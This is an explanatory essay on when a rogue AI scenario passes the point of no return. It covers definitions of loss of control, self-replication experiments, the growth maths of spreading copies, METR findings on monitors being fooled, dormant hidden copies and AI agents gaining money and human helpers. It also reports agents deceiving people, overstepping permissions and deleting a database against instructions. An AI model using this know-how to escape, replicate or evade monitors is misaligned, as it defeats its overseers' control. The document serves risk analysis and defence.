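# The point of no return in rogue AI scenarios: candidate thresholds compared

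## What "point of no return" means for a rogue AI

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside anyone's control and resists attempts to stop it. People who write about the danger often claim that past some point, recovery is impossible. Recovery means restoring human control and the ability to shape the future, even if some losses remain. Some place this point when the AI runs on computers that nobody else can switch off, or when it has money and human helpers. Others place it later, when a pathogen is released, when the AI is so embedded in power grids and networks that removing it would wreck them, or when it no longer needs people to keep it running. Each of these is a threshold, meaning an observable event proposed as the point of no return, and the choice among them determines how much time defenders believe they have.

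In a hypothetical case, an AI system has copied itself onto rented servers in four countries, and nobody knows how many copies there are. A police investigator who can seize machines in one country, and needs a warrant for each, thinks it is already too late because the copies spread faster than courts can issue warrants. An engineer at a large cloud company thinks there is still time because the big providers could all cut off the relevant class of machines for two days. That would probably eliminate the copies, though customers would lose billions. The investigator and the engineer agree on every fact about the AI but disagree about what anyone can do to stop it and how much that would cost.

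### The day of takeover and the day that matters

In *The date of AI Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argued that people who forecast AI disasters should focus on the day when those working to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. People usually define takeover as the day an AI or a group of AIs holds firm political control of the world. Kokotajlo thought his date might fall years before landmarks such as the world economy doubling within four years. He had career planning in mind, since a plan that takes years to produce results is a bad one if that date comes first.

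He gave three examples. In one, a superhuman AI agent is still confined, but nobody knows how to give it safe goals, rivals are about to build their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. He thinks it is already too late at that point, though conquest might take years. In another, weak and narrow AIs have spread through the economy, their abilities improve much faster than safety methods do, and so much money depends on them that political opposition blocks any slowdown. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion. Either persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously, or the community of people worried about AI has fallen apart.

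No AI holds power in any of these, and in the last two no single system is trying to take it. In support, Kokotajlo quoted the philosopher Toby Ord, who had said of existential risks in general that the time to focus on is when people can still act. Ord gave the example of climate change, where the effects arrive long after the actions that cause them. Kokotajlo also conceded that influence might decline over several years rather than vanish in a day, and that the decline could already have begun.

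One commenter thought that concession was too small and gave the example of a falling one-kilogram ball. The moment after which nobody can stop it hitting the ground depends on the strength of the net. The ball gains 9.8 kilogram-metres per second of momentum every second, so a net that can absorb 19.6 is useless after two seconds, and a net that can absorb 49 is useless after five. Nothing special happens to the ball at either time. The commenter concluded that nobody can use the point of no return to decide how strong a net to buy, because the strength of the net determines the point of no return.

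Kokotajlo agreed that the point of no return belongs to the map some agent or group uses and not to the world itself, and he noted that the post had tied it to a "we" from the start. The critic also argued that influence is lost gradually, and that a real pessimist should place most of the loss in the past, some of it at the founding of OpenAI and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on the problem. Kokotajlo answered that he measures the loss from the influence people have now, so the point comes when most of that is gone. This keeps the date out of the past by stipulation, but it doesn't resolve the critic's other complaint, because if the decline is smooth, someone still has to choose how little remaining influence marks the point of no return.

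One reader commented that if "could" covers everything physically possible, there is almost no point of no return, because a person could always type out the source code of a friendly superintelligence. Another pointed out that people's options shrink over time but their knowledge grows, so their chance of success need not fall steadily.

Defining the point of no return by political will raises a different problem, because lost will can return. One essay describes a "soft" point of no return, at which people could in theory still turn the AI systems off but lack the geopolitical will to do it. A reader replied that will fluctuates. A government that is indifferent today may become alarmed tomorrow, and voters who lose their jobs to AI may elect politicians who want to stop it. The essayist answered that the term covers only a world so captive that no independent will to govern remains, which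 is a much stronger condition and much harder to recognise from inside. Another commenter gave the small real example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI was able to withdraw when GPT-5 came out but then restored for paying customers because the public liked it.

### A definition with three settings

The falling ball suggests how to repair the concept. The point of no return is the time after which no action that defenders have, and will pay for, gives an acceptable chance of recovery. Nobody can get a date out of that sentence without first fixing what counts as recovery, which actions are available at what price, and what probability of success is enough. In symbols,

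$$T = \max\{\,t : \max_{a \in A} P(\text{recovery} \mid a \text{ begins at } t) \ge p\,\}$$

where $A$ is the set of actions that defenders have and will pay for, and $p$ is the lowest chance of success they will accept. $T$ is the last moment at which the best available action still reaches $p$.

Using the *last* such moment, rather than the first moment at which the chance falls below $p$, answers the objection about political will. A year of government indifference shrinks $A$ for that year, but if $A$ grows back while something in it can still work, the world has not passed the point of no return. The drawback is that people living through that year cannot be sure whether $A$ will grow back in time.

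The investigator and the engineer in the invented case use different sets $A$, so they date the point of no return differently. A third observer might count the case as recovered only if every copy of the AI is deleted, while the engineer would accept a few crippled copies still at large as long as people were firmly back in charge. That observer would declare the case lost earlier than the engineer would, even if all three agreed on every fact about the AI.

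### The same term in climate science

Climate researchers have had a formal definition of the point of no return for years, along with a model for calculating when that point falls. In *The point of no return for climate action*, Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018) asked how late the world could start cutting emissions and still meet a temperature target in 2100. They built a small statistical model of carbon dioxide and temperature that reproduces the spread of results from a large collection of climate simulations, then ran it many times from 2015 onwards. In the model, emissions grow by 1 percent a year until action begins, after which the share of renewable energy rises by a fixed number of percentage points each year. The point of no return is the earliest starting year for which too few of the runs stay below the target.

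The baseline assumes a warming limit of 2 °C above the pre-industrial level, a 67 percent chance of staying below it, and a renewables share that rises by two percentage points a year. These settings put the point of no return at 2035. Changing one setting at a time gives the following results.

| Change from the baseline | Setting | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 2035 |
| Limit of 1.5 °C | What counts as recovery | 2018 |
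| Renewables rise by five points a year | Available actions | 2045 |
| Fossil emissions stop at once | Available actions | 2051 |
| Large-scale removal of CO₂ from the air late in the century | Available actions | 2042 |
| 50 percent chance is enough | Probability | 2040 |
| 90 percent chance required | Probability | 2026 |
| 95 percent chance required | Probability | 2022 |

Every row assumes the same atmosphere. Faster cuts move the date ten years later, and requiring 95 percent certainty moves it thirteen years earlier. Changing the settings together moves the date for the 2 °C limit anywhere from 2022 to 2062. Some combinations have no date. With cuts at the baseline speed, for example, no starting year gave a 90 percent chance of staying under 1.5 °C. By comparison, when Aengenheyster and colleagues varied the model's physical parameters, the date moved by at most eight years and usually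 by four or fewer. Within this model, the date depends more on what people want and will do than on the remaining uncertainty about individual parameters.

Nothing changes abruptly in 2035 either. If the world starts the same moderate programme in 2040, the chance of staying under 2 °C is still 47 percent, which illustrates the critic's continuum. The point of no return is a threshold that someone chooses along that continuum, and it is useful to a planner provided that everyone remembers who chose it and with which settings.

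The comparison with climate has limits. In the climate model, each year of delay lowers the chance of success, so the first year that is too late comes right after the last year that works. In a rogue AI incident, the chance may rise as well as fall, because political will comes and goes and knowledge improves. Unlike carbon dioxide, a rogue AI could also adapt to the policy against it. The biggest difference is that nobody has a tested collection of simulations of rogue AI, so $P$ in the formula is a judgement, and two careful people could choose very different values.

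### What counts as losing control

Loss of control is different from the point of no return, because people may still be able to regain control of an AI after losing it. Official documents distinguish the two to varying degrees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026 by a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control "either extremely costly or impossible". The panel reported that experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some find extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them in time.

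The 2025 edition used a different phrase, "no clear path to regaining control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and others, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, kept that phrase. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had pointed out that "no clear path" leaves open whether a case counts if people could regain control only at enormous expense. Such a case does count under the International report's new wording.

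Bengio's panel concentrated on active loss of control, in which AI systems work against oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also includes in its definition control that people cede passively, such as by slowly becoming dependent on AI.

The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI defines loss of control much more broadly, as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Code is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission released it on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the rest of the Code's passage on loss of control, which lists possible sources including deception, self-replication and power-seeking. The passage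 does not address how hard it would be to regain control.

Stix and colleagues tested the definitions on a real incident in which a coding AI wiped a company's entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. One could argue that nobody was reliably directing the system, so the incident fits the European definition and loss of control has already happened. It does not fit the International report's definition, because regaining control was simple. The broader European definition suits a regulator who wants developers to report trouble early, but it doesn't help locate a point of no return. Usage in other industries doesn't help either. In road safety, for example, "loss of control" can mean a skid, and many drivers recover from skids.

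Some researchers define loss of control even more broadly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats control as the ability to set goals and reach them, which people can lose by degrees to systems far below superintelligence. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) start from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's definition, under which developers lose control once they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. They then narrow their study to AI that seeks power, reasoning that a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. Their review of 19 experiments rated the evidence for this kind of loss of control "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. It is also a poor guide to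 the systems of late 2026, because the experiments covered models released up to mid-2025.

The International report's definition is the most useful for deciding when it is too late, because it includes whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, classifies incidents first by which of these applies. If regaining control is extremely costly, defenders need a plan to contain the AI, eliminate the threat, and then recover. If it is impossible, only work done beforehand can help. Regaining control can be impossible even if humanity survives, as in a permanently bleak future where people live on the margins.

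He treats the line as movable, since strengthening infrastructure in advance can move a case from impossible to extremely costly. His examples include machinery that will not act without cryptographic authorisation built into the hardware, and rapid shutdown of energy systems that people operate by hand. In the formula, preparation adds actions to $A$.

Gruetzemacher's most severe response shuts down power and production and accepts catastrophic collateral damage to prevent something worse. If that is the only remedy left and a government would never order it, the government has, for practical purposes, passed the point of no return, even though recovery is "extremely costly" and not "impossible". Price is therefore interested in food supplies, medicines and backup power that could survive a shutdown, because leaders who expect to get through one are more likely to order it. Stix and colleagues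 grade outcomes by severity and persistence, and they draw a similar line between disasters that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost, and those that are maximally severe and permanent.

He also does not count containment as recovery under the definition, because it only halts the AI. If defenders lift the containment before they have eliminated the threat, dormant copies on scattered devices can start again, and the incident is back where it was.

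### Response window, response time and margin

A threshold becomes useful to defenders once they set it against a clock. The response window is the time between the start of a rogue AI incident and the chosen threshold. The response time is what defenders need to notice the incident, understand it, decide what to do and act. The margin is the difference:

$$\text{margin} = \underbrace{(t_{\text{threshold}} - t_{\text{start}})}_{\text{response window}} - \underbrace{(d_{\text{notice}} + d_{\text{understand}} + d_{\text{decide}} + d_{\text{act}})}_{\text{response time}}$$

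Here each $t$ is a date and each $d$ a duration. If the margin is negative, defenders are too late. In an invented example, the window is ten days and defenders need two days to notice, one to understand, four to decide and five to act, so the margin is minus two days. If they agree on the decision in advance and deciding takes one day instead of four, the margin becomes plus one day.

The window for action opens when the incident starts, even if nobody has noticed it. If an AI runs undetected for a week, defenders have a week less to respond. What counts as acting in time also depends on the threshold. The climate date is when emissions cuts must begin, because the model already accounts for the decades those cuts take. Defenders have to prevent an event such as the release of a pathogen, so their response must take effect, not just begin, before it happens.

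Gruetzemacher expects that some losses of control could unfold faster than people can make decisions. For accidental ones, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like the trading halts on a stock exchange, which cut decision time to almost nothing. For adversarial ones, such as a rogue AI, he wants deliberate escalation approved by someone with authority. Decision time therefore still counts toward the total response time in a rogue AI scenario, and may be the largest part of it.

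Each action has its own margin. Closing a single account is quick but works only while the AI depends on that account. A shutdown that several governments must agree on might still work much later, but reaching agreement takes time, so defenders can miss that deadline just as easily. Defenders have run out of time only when the margin is negative for every action they would be prepared to take. When dependence on AI builds up gradually, the margin is hard to calculate because nobody can say which day the incident began.

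## An AI running on computers its makers cannot switch off

Independent compute means computers that can run an AI and that neither its developer nor the authorities can switch off. Before an AI has it, the developer can end an incident by closing an account or cutting the power to a server. Afterwards, someone has to find the machines, and the AI may make new copies of itself while they look. Gaining independent compute is therefore one of the earliest events anyone has proposed as the point of no return.

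### The case that escape is already too late

In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a forum post from the GPT-4 era, a researcher at CeSIA, an AI safety centre in Paris, argued that an escaped AI would be past the point of no return if it could replicate, adapt and earn enough to cover its computing bills. To replicate, it would have to open an account with a cloud company, pay for a machine, install its weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) and start the new copy, all without human help. To adapt, it would have to change itself to avoid detection and shutdown, for example by altering its weights slightly so that a search for the known file misses them.

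The researcher thought it would probably be too late to stop such an AI once it was loose. People would already have shared the original model over file-sharing networks, where nobody can delete it. Shutting down the internet would cut off cities' supplies. Restarting every large cloud provider would not be enough, because an individual could download the model and launch it again, or a copy could sit inactive on a home computer. Removing every copy would be far too disruptive, but a single survivor could spread again.

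The researcher put a 60 percent probability on such an AI setting off an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control. This is a personal judgement that assumes an AI has reached full adaptation, and it does not cover how likely that is. The proposed mechanism is natural selection. Copies that are better at avoiding deletion leave more descendants, so the population ends up made of copies that protect themselves, whatever goals the first one had. In the long run these copies compete with people for energy and space.

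The researcher also conceded that early, poorly adapted versions would probably be "very dumb", that people might stop them if they caused enough disruption, and that useful AI systems would appear at the same time as harmful ones. The researcher did not expect the first replicating AIs to kill everyone, and guessed that the world had between six months and five years to act.

Some of the reasons for placing the point of no return here also apply to models that have already been released. Many capable models are free to download, so nobody could delete every copy, and anyone could restart one after a shutdown. Yet few people would date the point of no return to the release of the first such model. The argument therefore depends on the AI's ability to earn money, hide and change without help, and on selection working faster than the people trying to stop the AI.

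### Hard to eradicate, and still small

Commenters under the post accepted much of this but disagreed about its implications. One argued that an AI of roughly human ability could be hard to shut down completely even if the whole world tried. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run large models, are in use all over the world and mostly untracked. An AI could run as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security arrangements, so that finding one would not lead investigators to the rest. Insurgent groups and hacker networks have survived expensive campaigns in much the same way.

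The same commenter was careful not to claim that such an AI could get even 5 percent of the world's GPUs. Governments and companies could probably shut it out of most of the supply, and its position would get worse as manufacturers handled newer chips more carefully. The commenter also doubted that the main worry should be fairly dumb agents copying themselves until they cause a massive disaster.

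Another commenter argued that an escaped AI would have far less computing power than the companies building its successors, so it would have to be exceptionally good at replicating or improving itself to keep up. It might catch up if the world agreed to slow AI development sharply, but governments that could agree on that could probably also agree to throttle the escaped AI. The commenter added that the more work an AI does, the easier it is to detect and therefore to shut down.

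A third participant thought that fully cutting off escaped AIs might be considerably harder than slowing down the companies, and guessed that capable AIs at large would make a serious slowdown about 20 percent less likely to work. If that guess is roughly right, an escaped AI could do damage even without growing large, by weakening a slowdown that defenders were counting on for another purpose.

The commenters also roughly estimated what it would take to hide a very large model. They assumed a model of about 10 terabytes, spread over 20 machines with eight high-end GPUs each, connected by an ordinary data-centre network. The machines would use only 20 to 25 percent of their capacity because they would spend much of their time waiting for data from each other. So an escaped frontier model might well run on scattered hardware, but each running instance would tie up 160 expensive chips. Small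 models are much easier to hide but less capable.

### What the experiments measured

In 2025 the AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested seven leading models on the separate skills that replication requires. On 15 of 20 groups of tasks, the best model had a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. All the models failed a simulated identity check of the kind that banks use.

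In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a security research lab, published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, which tested both skills in one task. They told an AI agent to break into another computer, copy a working AI onto it and start the copy. They had built the target themselves, with one easy weakness and no defences, and had left login details where a successful intruder would find them. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

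Alibaba's Qwen models, whose weights are public, copied themselves. Claude and GPT had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen. The Claude and GPT results measure how well those models can set up an AI on a stolen machine, and no Claude or GPT model escaped. Air and colleagues left out runs in which the model refused the task, but the last column of the table includes them.

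| Model | AI that it copied | Success when the model did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% | 7% |
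| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |

Each rate comes from between 25 and 127 runs, so small differences mean little, but the rise from 6 to 81 percent in nine months is too large to be noise. The main obstacle came after the break-in. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64 percent of the runs it didn't refuse, but finished the job in only 19 percent, mostly because it lost track of the task while handing over to a second agent meant to do the copying. Air and colleagues think better supporting software would reduce such failures.

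The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They gave Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single GPU, one prompt on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next spread to India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, with no human help. The researchers stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working.

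This was one successful chain, and a typical attempt would go worse. If each step succeeded a third of the time, all three would succeed about once in 27 attempts. The researchers had also put each copy's next target at a known address, whereas an AI in the wild would have to search for one. In a laboratory version of the chain with Qwen3.5-122B, later copies completed the second step in 9 percent of the runs they didn't refuse and the third in 6 percent. The model refused 327 of the 421 runs at the third step and succeeded in six. It is reasonable to leave out refusals when measuring ability, but predictions of how such a population would grow have to count them, because a copy that refuses makes no further copies.

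Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were less impressed. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at a consultancy, described the experiment as a sequence of fairly standard intrusion tasks that any student of malware would recognise. He said the most powerful models currently need too many resources to copy themselves this way, and that criminals using AI to speed up familiar attacks are a more immediate worry. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who heads innovation at a business school, called it "a worm with a planner attached" and thought the new element was how quickly success rates had risen.

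A worm is a program that spreads itself between computers. Ordinary worms are tiny, but the larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, and Live Science's experts expected that moving files of that size across a monitored network would look suspicious. Air and colleagues addressed this kind of objection in their paper, writing that organisations that run AI routinely move files that large. Those organisations also own most of the machines that could host a copy, so the traffic may stand out least on the networks where a copy would have the most places to run.

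The planted weaknesses are a more serious limitation, which *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, June 2026) partly addresses. The researchers, from Fudan University and other institutions, built 300 test servers around 30 publicly known weaknesses in real software. Each server also ran one or three secure services, so an attacker had to work out which service was vulnerable. The AI agents received only the server's network address. Across 19 models, success rates ranged from 10.7 to 69.3 percent, and models that were more capable overall did better.

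Luo and colleagues measured break-ins to one server at a time. Their agents did not copy themselves, move on to other machines or face active defenders, and the researchers say that decoy systems and defences would change the success rates. They found that the best models failed mainly because of poor tools and poor use of them, and less because of weak reasoning. As with Palisade's failed handovers, better software could help without improving the underlying model.

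### How fast copies could multiply

The 54-minute figure suggests frightening arithmetic. Suppose that every copy makes one new copy every 54 minutes, nothing ever fails and nobody removes anything. The population doubles each time, and the time to reach 10,000 copies is

$$54 \times \log_2 10{,}000 \approx 54 \times 13.3 \approx 718 \text{ minutes},$$

or just under 12 hours. But the doubling is an assumption. In Palisade's chain each copy made one new copy and the researchers did not test whether it could go on to make more. If every copy reproduced only once, the population would grow by one every 54 minutes and take about 375 days to reach 10,000.

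Failed attempts slow the doubling. If each attempt takes 54 minutes and succeeds a third of the time, the population grows by a third per round and reaches 10,000 in about 29 hours. At a 6 percent success rate, reaching 10,000 takes about six days.

Removal matters more, because it can stop the growth completely. Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, the average number of new infections that each case causes. For copies of an AI, it is the average number of new copies that each one produces before defenders remove it. Above one the population grows, and below one it dies out. If $s$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, $L$ the average time a copy runs before removal, and $\tau$ the time each attempt takes, then

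$$R = \frac{s\,L}{\tau}.$$

With $\tau$ at 54 minutes and a copy that keeps trying throughout its life, the formula gives these values.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Copy runs for 2 hours | Copy runs for 12 hours | Copy runs for 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.2 | 13 | 267 |
| 33% | 0.7 | 4.4 | 89 |
| 6% | 0.1 | 0.8 | 16 |

Companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 industry report that Air and colleagues cite. At that pace, the number of copies would grow explosively even if only 6 percent of attempts succeeded. Defenders do have longer to react than the 54 minutes that the raw speed of copying suggests. If one attempt in three succeeds, removing each copy within 2.7 hours on average is enough to shrink the population, and at 6 percent they have 15 hours. Cutting the response time from ten days to three hours would require a specific alert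 telling defenders what to look for.

The supply of machines imposes a separate limit. The formula assumes that every attempt finds a free machine that can run the AI. If there are $K$ suitable machines in the world and copies already occupy $N$ of them, a share $N/K$ of attempts is wasted. Growth stops when each copy replaces itself exactly once, which happens at

$$N = K\left(1 - \frac{1}{R}\right).$$

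In an invented example with 5,000 suitable machines ($K$) and a reproduction number ($R$) of 4, the population of copies levels off at 3,750 and never reaches 10,000. If defenders remove copies twice as fast, $R$ falls to 2 and the population settles at 2,500. If they double their speed again, $R$ falls to 1 and the copies die out. Repairing vulnerable machines lowers $K$, and it lowers $R$ if the AI then wastes more of its attempts on machines it can't enter.

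Nobody knows what $K$ is. Air and colleagues say that only a small fraction of servers on the internet have suitable GPUs, and that finding ones an AI could reach and break into is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. They expect this bottleneck to ease as capable models shrink and GPUs spread. An AI that could pay for its machines would not need to break into any.

One experiment measured growth in a harder setting. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), researchers released an AI-driven worm into a closed virtual network, where it planned its attacks from its own survey of the machines. In seven days it spread to an average of 20.4 machines over about five generations. If the growth was steady, the number of infected machines doubled roughly every 38 hours, and reaching 10,000 machines at that rate would take three weeks rather than 12 hours. A closed network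 has a limited number of targets, so the worm might have spread faster or slower elsewhere. It also exploited three weaknesses made public only after its model's training ended, by reading published warnings about them. This is a modest version of the adaptation that CeSIA's researcher worried about, achieved with a freely available model on one GPU.

### Persisting, growing and winning

The phrase "it can replicate" tends to blur three different outcomes. An AI persists if at least one copy always survives. It can do so with a steady population, or with no running copies if someone has saved the weights. It grows while its reproduction number stays above one and there are machines left to take. It wins if it gains enough power that people can no longer restore control by any means they would accept.

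CeSIA's researcher expected the number of copies to level off, and compared the result to an endemic virus. People live with endemic viruses and remain in charge of the world. Recovery allows for some losses, so an AI that persists at a low level has not taken the world past the point of no return. An AI that keeps growing might, depending on what it can do with the machines it has. Ten thousand copies of a model that fits on one GPU would be a serious criminal nuisance, but their combined computing power would be a small fraction of what the large AI companies use.

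The researcher would answer that selection changes whatever persists for long enough until it can win. Selection needs differences that copies pass on to their descendants, and Palisade's copies all carried the same weights and prompt. However, Air and colleagues found that each copy set itself up differently, with its own file locations and start-up scripts, so selection could favour set-ups that are harder to notice. It couldn't make the model more capable, because the AI would have to retrain itself for that. Small adjustments take little computing power, but large gains in ability take a lot, and computing power is what an escaped AI would have least of.

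Persistence is more dangerous than the commenters allowed, because a rogue system could improve more cheaply by switching models. Air and colleagues mention that it might switch to a different model to lower its hardware requirements. A system that can do this could also upgrade each time a developer released a better free model, and so improve at about the pace of open AI development without paying for any research, though it would still lag behind the best private models. The new model might not share the old one's goals, so it is unclear whether the original AI would want to switch, but this would not deter a criminal operating one.

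The disagreement is about whether defenders improve faster than the AI that survives. If they do, a persistent AI becomes a smaller problem each year. If they don't, perhaps because free models keep getting better at hacking while old servers remain unrepaired, an AI that was only a nuisance at first could become impossible to contain, and tolerating it would have been the mistake. Nobody has data on this, because no AI is known to have persisted in the wild while people were trying to remove it.

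### Before the escape and just after it

Before an AI can hold independent compute, it has to escape from computers where its developer can switch it off. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined how likely the first steps were at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI agents.

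METR asked whether those agents could start a rogue deployment, which it defines as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". Such a deployment might run entirely on the company's own machines, which the company could still turn off. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust.

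According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do, the skills an escaped AI would need most. METR judged that they could not hide a sizeable rogue deployment from an active investigation, or keep one going if the company made shutting it down a priority.

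The evidence on motive was mixed. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish or appear to finish. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent did something egregious to gain long-term power. Air and colleagues report that the AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations. An agent might still start a rogue deployment as a shortcut on a task, and the lack of observed attempts to take power is only weak reassurance against that.

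METR reported that AI companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. Because current models do their hard thinking in readable text, METR thought they would find it very hard to evade monitors in the same way. That protection depends on models continuing to think in readable text.

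METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so its conclusion describes early 2026 and may no longer hold. The companies could silently withdraw from the exercise or redact private information, and METR says it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. The published findings may therefore be slightly more favorable to the companies than the full evidence, though METR stands by its conclusions.

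An AI that escapes is unusually vulnerable for a brief period. Gruetzemacher describes a highly capable system that has recently begun operating independently but has no backup machines, has not spread to many places, and still depends on computers and networks that investigators can identify. He treats this phase as narrow and urgent, and distinguishes it from a swarm of less capable copies that are hard to eradicate together. A capable AI that survives the early phase can embed itself in systems people depend on and prepare countermeasures against containment.

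The reproduction number helps explain why the early period matters so much. In a standard model of births and deaths, where copies multiply and disappear independently and at random, a population that starts with $n$ copies and has a reproduction number $R$ above one dies out by chance with probability $(1/R)^n$. If $R$ is 4, routine removals alone have a one in four chance of eliminating a single escaped copy, a one in 64 chance of eliminating three, and about a one in a million chance of eliminating ten. Once there are that many copies, defenders can't rely on luck and have to push the reproduction number below one or remove most copies in one coordinated operation.

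Real copies are not independent, which can help defenders. If all ten run at the same cloud company, one phone call might remove them. To avoid this, a clever AI would spread its copies over several companies and countries as soon as it could, as Palisade's researchers did with their four machines.

### Copies that lie dormant

Gruetzemacher gives an example of how dormant copies could outlast containment. Before anyone contains it, an AI splits up its weights and hides the pieces on many people's home devices. It leaves behind a small program that monitors the news and, when governments start relaxing their emergency measures, reassembles and restarts the AI. He concedes that the AI would need a great many stolen logins to set this up. It would also run very slowly on home devices, but it would restart with information about how its first attempt failed.

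Methods that work against active copies fail against a dormant one. It uses almost no computing power, sends almost no traffic and makes no new copies, so nothing draws attention to it. Its reproduction number is zero while it is dormant, and defenders who counted only running copies would wrongly conclude that they had won.

Gruetzemacher discusses a few remedies, all of which have problems. Vermeer, a researcher at RAND, has proposed AI programs that find and delete rogue copies, but Gruetzemacher points out that these programs would probably need to be as unconstrained as the copies they target. Leaving containment in place indefinitely would also work, as would replacing the affected computers and network equipment, which he thinks would give nearly complete confidence that the AI was gone. He doubts that anyone would pay for replacement unless the damage had already come close to threatening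 humanity's existence.

If defenders insist on deleting every copy of the AI, the point of no return comes when the first copy reaches a machine that nobody can inspect. Palisade's agents needed less than an hour to set up a copy on a new machine. Defenders have much longer if they can accept a few weak copies surviving, as long as they keep looking for dormant copies that become active.

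## Money and human helpers

An AI running on stolen machines can lose them whenever an owner notices. If it has money, it can instead rent machines from companies that have a financial reason to keep it as a customer. Human helpers can supply much of what else it needs. A commenter on the CeSIA researcher's post listed ways that recruits could get chips for an escaped AI, such as buying them in shops, accepting deliveries, or founding sham AI start-ups to order them. Recruits can also provide legal cover. A bank's identity check may stop an AI, but anyone with a passport could open an account and hand over the login. Recruits who work in a government or a cloud company could argue against shutting the AI down.

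Defenders need different ways to cut off a rogue AI's money and its human helpers. A bank can freeze an account in a day without the owner's consent, but helpers can keep helping until they change their minds or lose the opportunity.

### Agents that already pay and hire

AI agents already spend money and hire people openly, with their owners' permission. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses, put an agent called Luna in charge of a shop with a budget and a corporate card. According to Retail Customer Experience, a trade publication, Luna chose the products and prices, advertised jobs, reviewed applications and picked the staff, who did the physical work. Fortune (2026) reported that when a café run the same way needed a barista, the lead agent also held phone interviews and made the offers.

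RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents pay people for errands. Its founders say on the site of Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, that agents can write code and spend money but can't take photographs inside a shop. Semafor reported that RentAHuman had more than 11,000 job advertisements, and that an agent helping to run a convention had paid a person to deliver beer when supplies ran low. Demand may be lower than the number of advertisements suggests. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman and didn't make a single cent* (2026) describes a reporter's failure to earn any money on the site.

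None of these agents is rogue, and the companies behind them can cancel the cards. An escaped AI would need its own income, but it might not have to steal it. The North Korean government has reportedly sent thousands of people around the world to fund its weapons programme by getting remote IT jobs through deception. The FBI used complaints to identify dozens of companies that had hired such workers, according to its *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). An AI able to do the same jobs could draw a salary for months before any employer had a reason to complain.

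### What defenders can freeze

Defenders can move quickly against stolen money because it has a victim who can report it. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* describes how the bureau's Recovery Asset Team tries to freeze payments that people made because of fraud. The victim asks their own bank to recall the payment and files a complaint online. If the case meets the team's criteria, the team sends the details to a known contact at the receiving bank and asks for a freeze. If the money has already moved to another bank, the team can ask that bank too.

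These are the results for 2025. The international row comes from subtracting the domestic figures from the totals.

| Payments | Cases | Amount at stake | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the United States | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |
| To other countries | 326 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% |
| All | 3,900 | $1,164 million | $679 million | 58% |

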